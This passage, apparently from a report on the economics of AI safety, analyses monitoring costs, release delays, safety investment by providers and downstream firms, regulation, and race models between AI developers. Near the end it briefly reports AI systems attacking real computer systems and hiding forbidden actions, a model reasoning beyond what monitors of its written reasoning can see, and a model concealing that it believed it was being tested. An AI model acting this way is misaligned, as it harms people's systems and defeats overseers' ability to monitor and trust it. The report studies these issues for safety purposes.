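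Monitoring takes a much larger share of profit from a company with thin margins. If inference costs $80 per $100 of revenue, a 20 percent overhead takes $16 of the $20 margin, compared with $10 of a $50 margin if inference costs $50. In late 2025, OpenAI had better compute margins than Anthropic on paying accounts, according to The Information (cited in Bergen 2025), so the same overhead on those accounts would have taken a larger share of Anthropic's margin.

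The company could raise its prices by 10 percent to recover the $10, but some customers would leave. Much of OpenAI's monitoring covers training and tests that no customer pays for, so that part reduces how much research OpenAI can do rather than its margin on sales.

### Removing a dangerous ability

A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) cannot monitor other people's copies or recall them. It has to build any lasting protection into the model before release, which may make the model less capable.

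The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. The removal doubled the failure rate and put the model behind V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's competitor DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent.

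Moonshot wanted the lower hacking score, so it hurts the company only to the extent that honest customers need the same skill. A security firm that tests its clients' networks might now choose DeepSeek. Most programmers probably wouldn't notice a difference, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. But the published comparison between the two versions of Kimi covers only hacking, so the cuts may also have made the model worse at ordinary programming.

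The safety gain was also modest. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent of the hacking tasks, so the new model is far more dangerous even after the cuts.

### What a two-week delay costs

Delay can easily cost more than all the testing. For example, a new model might earn $5 million a day more than the one it replaces, after the cost of serving customers. If the company releases it two weeks late and its successor still arrives on schedule, the company loses $70 million. If the delay also lets a competitor win customers worth $200,000 a day for a year, the company loses another $73 million.

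These figures are invented, but real models are also short-lived. OpenAI's GPT-5 lasted four months, and Epoch AI estimates that it probably did not earn back what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before its launch. Two weeks is about an eighth of that lifespan. The loss is smaller if the successor is also two weeks late, because the company then sells the delayed model for as long as planned.

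A company with these numbers should pay for more testers to finish the work sooner, because saving one day is worth $5 million, more than eight times the cost of the $600,000 campaign. Its managers will also be tempted to skip a slow test, even if it costs almost nothing to run.

The cost of delays during development is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much the unfinished research would have earned. OpenAI said its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A significant number of its Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold when it announced its monitor. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so some of the delay fell on capability research.

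### When there is no spare compute

The margin example assumed that the company could buy more computing power for its monitor. But shortages of computing power can limit how much AI companies sell, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

If the company is limited to $50 of compute and the monitor raises the compute needed per request by 20 percent, it can serve only 83 percent as many requests as before (100/1.2). Its revenue falls from $100 to $83.33 and its margin from $50 to $33.33.

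| Monitoring overhead | Margin if the company can buy more compute | Margin if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1% | $49.50 | $49.01 |
| 20% | $40.00 | $33.33 |
| 23.7% | $38.15 | $30.84 |

The opportunity cost of the 20 percent monitor is therefore $16.67, not $10. The company could keep serving everyone by taking the compute from capability research, but that would delay its next model.

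### Customers or capability research

Gan models the choice between these two sources of safety compute during a "takeoff period", in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. In the model, a regulator divides one company's compute among customers, capability research and safety research to minimise the probability that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator can cut service to customers by only a limited amount and can't delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

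In Gan's "full speed" scenario, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumed the compute shares and took the length and probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results depend on those judgements and are not forecasts.

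Every use of compute has diminishing returns. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows it by about 29 percent at a given stage and date. The value of the service to customers also follows a square root. If s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety research, safety knowledge accumulates in proportion to

½ + ½√(s/5)

Learning runs at half its full speed even with no dedicated compute, and doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds it up by about a fifth. Accumulated knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so knowledge gained early is especially valuable.

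Taking compute for safety research from capability research, rather than from customers, delays new capabilities. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also exposes people for longer to each dangerous system along the way. In Gan's main case, where safety research already gets 14.8 percent of compute and customers get 35.2 percent, the extra time for learning matters more. Moving one more percentage point of compute to safety reduces the danger 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

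Customers lose service whether the compute comes from them or from capability research. If a point of compute is taken directly from customers, they lose about 1.3 percent of the value of the service they would receive during the period at full speed. A point from capability research is 25 percent more effective, so it is the better choice if customers lose less than about 1.6 percent. They lose service in this case because better models arrive later and because the period ends later, which delays the release of capability research's compute. If customers can use all of the released compute, they lose 2.1 percent in total, and taking the point directly from them is better. If they can use none of it, they lose 1.2 percent, and taking it from capability research is better.

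Gan expresses the dividing line as the share of compute that customers get after the period ends. Raising their share from 35.2 percent to the maximum of 95 percent increases the value of their service by √(95/35.2) − 1, or 64 percent. Raising it to only 45 percent adds 13 percent. Taking compute from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when the gain is 34 percent, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5 percent. Extra safety compute should come from customers if their share will be higher than that, and from both sources if it will be lower.

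In the main results, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the period. With a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if safety research's share of compute starts above a third and drops back to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the probability by less than another percentage point. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

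The reductions depend on how productive safety research is. Gan guessed at this productivity, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. At a tenth of that productivity, slowing capability research reduces the danger less than taking compute from customers does, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer while safety research makes little progress.

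Which source is cheaper also depends on how compute is split at the start. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute instead of 50, it is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers can use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

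The result depends even more on how quickly the value of extra service diminishes. If that value follows a fourth root instead of a square root, the threshold rises to 240 percent, and taking compute from capability research always costs less. If the exponent is ¾, the threshold falls to 43 percent, and taking compute from customers costs less in both cases. Gan notes that short-run estimates of demand for AI tokens imply that the value diminishes quickly, which favours taking compute from capability research. Customers who have had time to build AI into their work may respond differently, so the model is useful for identifying the factors that matter but can't reliably show where the compute should come from.

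The model also doesn't predict what a company will do, because it includes no prices and its company has no aims of its own. A profit-seeking company would compare lost sales with the cost of delaying a model. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of Gan's period by 0.11 months, or about 3.3 days. At $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, the delay would cost about $17 million.

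### Does cheaper safety work lead to more of it?

Costs have fallen fastest for simple checks. Anthropic's classifier overhead fell from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent, and researchers can often rank models on question lists with a hundredth of the original compute. For agent tests, Hugging Face reports cost reductions of only 2 to 3.5 times, and no general way to cut the cost of tests in which an agent has to train a model. As companies move from chatbots to agents, more of their safety work involves these expensive tests. They could save money by sharing detailed results, since companies, academics and auditors now often pay to run the same tests.

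Anthropic's experience with its classifiers suggests that companies use a monitor more when it costs less. The first version's costs limited its deployment, and Anthropic ran the cheaper one on real traffic. Anthropic's spending on monitoring could still have fallen. A monitor that adds 23.7 percent to the compute for each request adds about 2.4 percent to a company's total inference compute if it runs on a tenth of traffic. A monitor that adds 1 percent to each request adds only 1 percent to the total, even if it runs on all traffic.

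The Gordon–Loeb model produces a similar result. In the earlier example, a product has a 50 percent chance of causing a $100 million failure. If safety work becomes four times cheaper, α rises from 1 to 4 per $1 million.

| Borne share | Safety spending before | Safety spending after | Chance of failure before | Chance of failure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.07m | $3.29m | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | $1.24m | $0.87m | 22% | 11% |
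| 2% | $0 | $0.25m | 50% | 25% |

All three companies buy more safety work, and the chance of failure halves. But only the company that previously spent nothing increases its budget, while the other two spend less.

Lower prices don't explain every increase in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. In August 2026 it extended monitoring to many more, at an overhead of 20 percent, and said it did so because its models had become more dangerous.

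## When customers pay for safety

A company can recover some of its safety spending by charging more for a safer product, or by losing fewer customers after accidents. Either way, customers have to notice the difference. They can judge a chatbot's speed and writing style in an afternoon, but they may use it for years without learning how it would respond to a suicidal teenager.

### What buyers cannot see

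In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, the worst of which Americans call lemons. *The Economics of Security* (2012), a listener's notes on a talk by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes a market with 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $1,500. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $1,000.

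Anderson thought security software had the same problem, because few buyers can tell a good encryption product from a mediocre one. His 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as missing technology does.

AI companies could spend too little on safety if customers can't tell which chatbots are safe. Suppose customers would pay $20 a month for a chatbot they knew was safe and $14 for one they knew was less safe, and the safety work costs $3 a month per customer. The work is then worth $6 to each customer, twice what it costs. But if customers can't tell the difference, a company that drops the safety work saves $3 per customer and loses no sales. Its competitors follow, customers learn to expect less safe chatbots, and the price falls to $14. Each company then earns $3 a month less per customer than it would if customers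 could tell how safe the chatbots were.

Sellers of good products can sometimes escape this trap by offering a warranty, which costs them less than it would cost a careless competitor. But they have to know how good their product is. The blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects to Anderson's argument, saying that security sellers know as little about their products' quality as buyers do. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This is weak support, because these companies were mostly buyers of security products. But the objection may well apply to AI. A model can behave differently in tests and in use, so a company may not know its own accident rate well enough to reveal it to customers.

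Even customers who can tell how safe a product is may pay only for their own safety. *Information Security Economics* recounts a point the economist Hal Varian made in 2000, when a typical virus used people's computers to attack the websites of companies like Amazon. A consumer might spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying her hard disk, but she is less likely to spend it to protect a rich company. Likewise, a patient might pay for a chatbot that never gets a dose wrong, but few people would pay extra for one that refuses to write scam emails for other users.

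Some customers may even prefer the less safe product. In Anderson's account, companies need outside programmers to build applications for a new software platform, so they leave it open at first, even if that makes it insecure, and lock it down later.

### What business customers can demand

A large business can do more than a consumer to make sure it buys a safe product. A bank that wants a chatbot can put every bidder through the same tests and write into the contract who pays for an accident. If careless bidders fail the tests, safer bidders win sales even though the bank never pays separately for safety. Smaller customers could rely on certificates instead, but these help only if they are harder for careless companies to get than for careful ones. A certificate that confirms only that a company has written safety procedures doesn't help, because a careless company can write them just as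 cheaply.

The prices customers pay are better evidence of demand for safety than surveys are, because a manager can tell a pollster that safety matters without spending anything. But safety scores often rise with a model's general ability, so a customer who pays more for a safer model may be paying for its ability instead.

OpenAI isn't billing customers for its new monitor, despite the 20 percent overhead. It apparently doesn't expect to sell monitoring as an extra, although it may expect monitoring to prevent accidents that would drive customers away. Safety may also be hard to sell because customers notice a wrong refusal immediately but never see the attacks that classifiers stop. Wrong refusals were one of the two problems that limited deployment of Anthropic's first classifiers.

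### One provider and several downstream firms

Accidents can reveal poor quality after the sale. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety work this produces when one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies, and one agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to customers who ask about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation but does not directly harm the provider.

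The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and demand determines the prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy works backwards from the last step. For each unit a firm sells, production and accidents together cost

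a + b/N^β

where N is the amount of safety training behind the product. The cost that would remain after perfect training is a, while b is the cost of preventable accidents when N is 1, and β describes how quickly training reduces that cost. One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas has the same form.

Both companies contribute to N, which equals k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own training and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general training examples help a travel agency less than examples from its own customers. The provider starts at n = 1, which represents the model's safety before any additional training.

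Let A be the profit that a firm loses for each dollar added to its unit cost, and λ the price of one unit of its own training. The firm wants to minimise Ab/N^β + λk. One more unit of training saves it βbA/N^(β+1) and costs λ. These are equal when N reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm therefore buys k_m − n^ρ units, or none if the provider has already done enough.

For example, suppose that β is 1, preventable accidents would cost a firm $1 million without further training, and each unit of training costs the firm $10,000. Then bA/λ is 100 and k_m is 10. At that level, preventable accidents cost the firm $100,000. If the provider's training is worth 4 units to the firm, the firm buys the other 6. If the provider's training were worth 5 units, the firm would buy only 5, and its customers would be no safer.

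The result depends heavily on b. If customers never hear about accidents and nobody punishes the firm for them, b is small, the firm does little safety training, and the lemons problem returns.

### Why firms may do more than the industry wants

A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Because each agency ignores the losses this causes the others, it does more safety training than would maximise their combined profit.

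The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity by γ, which is close to 0 for unrelated products and close to 1 for near-perfect substitutes. A firm's A is larger than the industry's by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

With five firms and a γ of 0.8, the factor is 3.7. If β is 1, each firm then wants 1.9 times as much training as would be best for the industry.

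That isn't necessarily too much for society. Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which adds customers' gains from the products to the companies' profits. Five firms exceed the level of training that maximises market welfare only if γ is above about 0.59, and two firms never exceed it. With five firms and a γ of 0.8, the firms do 9 percent more training than would maximise market welfare. But market welfare leaves out any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for. If training could eventually prevent all of that harm, the firms in that case do too little once the harm is more than about 22 percent of their own preventable accident costs.

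Adding competitors can reduce safety work, because each firm sells less and so gains less from making each sale safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's preferred level of training by 20 percent.

### Why the provider may do too little

In Tsoy's main model, the provider doesn't pay for any accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety. A safer AI model saves money for the firms that use it, and the provider gets part of that saving through higher fees.

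Suppose the five firms each want 10 units of training, as before, and each splits its gain from using the model equally with the provider through a fixed subscription. If ρ is ½ and each unit of training costs the provider $3,125, the provider chooses n = 16, which is worth √16, or 4 units, to each firm.

Going from 16 to 64 would cost the provider another $150,000 and double the value of its training to 8 units per firm. The five firms could then each buy 4 fewer units, saving $200,000 in total. But the provider would collect only half of this, $100,000, so it would lose $50,000. It therefore stops at 16, even though 64 would provide the same safety for $50,000 less in total.

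Together, the firms would be willing to pay for the extra training. But they negotiate after the provider has done it, when they can get the benefit without covering its cost. Tsoy finds that the provider invests even less if it charges by the token, because that raises the cost of every sale.

A larger customer base helps because the provider's training benefits every firm. With 25 firms that each had as much at stake as the original five, the provider would reach a level of 12.6 by itself. The firms wanted only 10, so they would do no safety training of their own.

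### What standards, fines and subsidies do

Tsoy's formulas give these results for the example with five firms:

| Policy | Provider's training, in units to each firm | Firm's own training | Total level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Finished products must reach 15 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Provider must reach n = 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Fines double firms' preventable accident costs | 4 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
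| Subsidy pays half of firms' training costs | 2 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| Subsidy pays half of provider's training costs | 8 | 2 | 10 |

A minimum standard for finished products affects firms only if it is above the safety level of 10 they already want. A standard of 15 makes each firm spend another $50,000 on training, which reduces its accident costs by only $33,000. The provider bears some of the remaining $17,000 through lower fees. If the standard is too strict, the firms stop using the model.

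A minimum standard for the provider can lower the cost of safety without improving safety. At n = 64, the firms cut their own training by as much as the provider's contribution rises, so the total does not change. The total exceeds 10 only if the provider goes beyond n = 100. Regulators who audit only the provider could therefore see a large improvement even though the public is no safer.

Fines work by raising b. They help less if they also punish accidents that no training could have prevented, because this raises a, makes each sale less profitable and reduces how much training a firm wants.

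Subsidies raise safety without reducing profits, but taxpayers fund them. As long as the firms do some of their own training, only a subsidy to the firms raises the total. A subsidy to the provider corrects its underinvestment, and Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents, in a version where the provider and each firm bargain over both the fee and the firm's training. If a regulator simply moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to compensate and nobody changes their safety work. This result requires both the provider and the firm to be able to pay, so it doesn't hold if a bad accident would bankrupt the firm.

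These results apply to everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more training. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The main model assumes identical firms, but unequal ones behave in much the same way, so that assumption seems fairly harmless. The assumption of perfect enforcement is harder to accept, because a real firm might hide accidents instead of preventing them. Tsoy also assumes that the savings from AI and the costs of accidents are both small compared with the rest of the business. This could describe a travel agency with a chatbot, but not a start-up whose only product is a chatbot.

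### How a weak standard can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak minimum standard applied only to downstream firms can make products less safe.

The simplest model has one provider and one downstream firm. The product's revenue is proportional to its safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. The companies agree on how to share the revenue before either does any work.

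Suppose two companies share a product's revenue equally. Revenue equals the product's safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the companies already achieve. The provider can stop its safety work, because the downstream firm must reach 0.49 anyway or leave the market. Doing all the work costs the firm 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays and makes almost no profit. Safety falls to 0.49, and the provider earns more than before because it also receives 0.245 but has no costs.

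The fall in safety is small here, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak standard backfires whenever a fixed split gives both companies a share of the revenue.

Regulating both companies can make both better off. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't achieve this with an informal promise, because the downstream firm would do less than it agreed to once the provider had finished its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies call for regulation.

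Minimum standards never reduce safety in Tsoy's model, largely because the companies bargain after the provider has invested. If the provider in the earlier example did no additional training, it would save about $47,000. The five firms would spend another $150,000 to make up for it, and the provider's fees would fall by half of that, $75,000. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix the provider's share before it invests, so the downstream firm bears the whole cost of the provider's cuts.

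Changing the timing alone removes the problem from their example. If the provider invests first and the companies then agree on a fixed fee that splits the downstream firm's profit equally, the provider adds 0.25, the firm adds 0.5, and a standard of 0.49 changes nothing. Tsoy also attributes the difference to the quadratic costs and the lack of competing downstream firms.

Real contracts could work either way. A firm that commits to several years of revenue sharing before the provider builds its next model is exposed to the cost-cutting that Laufer and colleagues describe. A firm that tests each new model and then renegotiates has more protection. A weak standard for downstream firms is therefore riskier in industries with long contracts.

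### Safety work that helps to sell the product

In both models, companies benefit from safety work because it improves a product they sell. Reliability work clearly fits, since a coding agent that stops deleting files will keep more customers. Misuse filters can also protect sales by preventing scandals that would make businesses reluctant to use the product.

Research on how to control much more capable future systems is harder to justify commercially. Suppose a project costs $10 million and its published results would eventually save each of ten AI companies $4 million. The ten companies together would gain $30 million after costs, but a company that paid for the project alone would lose $6 million. Keeping the results secret would help that company only if it could sell them or use them to win customers.

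Profit-seeking companies should therefore favour safety research that helps their current products. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has moved in roughly this direction. The team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

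The team's stated reasons concern safety, not sales. Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand bad behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict the effects of training. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning may become less effective. The team has also spent more time investigating why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Scientific prospects mattered too, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better.

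A commercial motive could still have contributed, since customers also dislike AI systems that attack computers and hide the evidence. But a charity with the same worries and research results might have made the same choice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving practical safety problems. Commercial pressure or disappointment with the older research could explain why the two competitors moved in the same direction.

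Safety research that helps a company's own product can also benefit outsiders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers also released their code and versions of the tool for popular open models, so other companies can use safety research that Anthropic paid for.

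Long-term research can have commercial value too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the start-up Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the prospects for understanding how models work may be much better than many had feared. OpenAI can read that essay for free, so an acquisition would mainly buy the researchers and their future work.

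## How competition between AI companies affects safety effort

A company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a rival that tests less. The rival has the same worry, so both may do less safety work than they would if they could trust each other. Competition among firms that sell everyday chatbots can instead increase safety work, as it did for Tsoy's travel agencies. But companies racing to build the most powerful AI are competing for a much larger prize, and a disaster could hurt all of them no matter who causes it.

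### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

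A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures hostility between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second constant, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, a team with no capability that takes no precautions ties with a team of maximum capability that takes every precaution.

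Two teams are racing, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Each team's AI works with probability s, its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A rival's success is worth nothing to a team, so winning instead of losing is worth s. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.01 × ½. Lowering safety benefits a team as long as s is above ½, so both teams end up at ½ and the race ends in disaster half the time.

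Neither team benefits when both cut precautions. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, but its expected payoff falls from ½ to ¼. Without enforcement, the teams wouldn't keep a promise of complete safety, because a team that first cut its safety level by 0.01 would gain 0.01 and lose only 0.005.

### More teams, more hostility and more information

With n teams that don't know anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team wins less often and so is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

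| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous in every case compared. If two fully hostile teams each know only their own capability, each sets its safety level at half its capability. Even the most capable possible team then chooses a safety level of only ½, and weaker teams take bigger risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behavior in people, with participants who were behind choosing unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions.

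If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 and still win. If it chose 0.3, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and the rival would prefer almost a one-in-ten chance of success to certain defeat.

Adding teams to a race can lower the risk of disaster when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams cut the most corners, and they are unlikely to win a large race. In the model, when the relative importance of capability (µ) is 5 and the enmity between teams (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

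The finding about information is less secure than the others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Both results concern information about how capable the teams are, so neither is an argument against inspecting safety work.

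### When better performance makes safety harder

Jensen and colleagues replace random capability with computing power that companies buy. Each company divides its compute between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α / p^θ

Here s is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so an s of 3 means a 75 percent chance of not causing one. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A and B describe how productive the compute is, and α and β describe how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The constant θ sets the strength of the safety tax, so that a 1 percent rise in performance lowers the safety odds by about θ percent.

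Cheaper compute can therefore raise or lower safety. Suppose α and β are both ½, and a company with a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster quadruples the compute it uses for performance and the compute it uses for safety. If θ is ½, its chance rises to 81 percent. If θ is 2, its chance falls to 60 percent, because the better-performing system is much harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when identical companies respond to each other. Higher compute prices then improve safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

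They also find that a large enough subsidy to one company can make disaster as unlikely as a government wants, because the other companies can no longer compete and the favoured company has no need to cut corners. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by making the race closer. Even subsidising a company that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often reduces safety, which weakens the case for supporting an AI company mainly because it seems a little more careful.

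### Racing for a prize that may not be worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

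When enough firms compete, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose by it. In an invented example, two firms each have an even chance of winning a $10 billion prize, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $20 billion. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, and each firm expects to lose $7.5 billion. If one quits and the other continues, the chance falls to 40 percent, but the firm that quit expects to lose $8 billion. Both therefore stay in, although neither would lose anything if both stopped. This reasoning could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions on building it.

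In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make development safer because firms can put them toward both speed and safety, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026).

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, using the takeoff period from Gan's earlier model of compute. In the model, racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share of compute for capability research at all three to maximise their joint payoff, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

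The difference comes from how much danger a company will accept to save a month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks (a total of 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe). Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025, while a racing company accepts it only if the reduction is at least 0.083. Of that 0.083, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from disregarding the other two companies' losses, and about 0.075 from the hope of winning the prize.

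The large role of the prize is partly an assumption. Gan set the value of a head start so that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research, which means the prize accounts for whatever the other two forces don't. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap in risk on average.

A winner-takes-all prize may also be unrealistic. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first seller. If so, companies would have much less reason to race. In Gan's model, the incentive to race disappears if every company publishes its capability findings at once, because nobody can get ahead. But companies may still race if they believe in a lasting prize, even if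 none exists.

Gan holds the share of compute for safety research fixed and tests the effect of making that research 25 percent more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they race faster because the danger is lower, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Real companies might speed up less, since those in Gan's model take the extra research compute from customers without losing any revenue.

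### When competition makes companies more careful

Competition can raise safety effort if an accident sends customers to a rival. A monopolist whose product fails might pay $10 million in refunds and keep its customers, because they have nowhere else to go. If it had a competitor, the same failure might also cost it customers worth $40 million. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, the added loss would raise safety spending from $1.24 million to $4 million and lower the chance of failure from 22 to 10 percent.

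That effect is weaker if competition also reduces profits. If the lost customers are worth only $20 million, the company spends $2.87 million on safety. The effect disappears if the accident frightens customers away from every company's products, because no company can then win customers by having been careful.

Competition also does less damage to safety when unsafe products perform badly. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. The safety tax, θ, is then close to zero or negative, and companies can maintain high safety levels in a close race. This probably applies more to a coding agent that deletes files than to a chatbot that helps a poisoner, because the poisoner's victims aren't the chatbot's customers.

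*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead companies to release their systems too early, especially when those systems are similar. But companies may also wait too long so that they can learn from their rivals' mistakes, in which case too few enter the market.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy a competitor's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise a practice because they want the job, and that the best company in the industry may still be far from safe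 enough. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits can see, so it should favour published policies over work such as reviewing monitoring alerts.

### Weakened promises to pause

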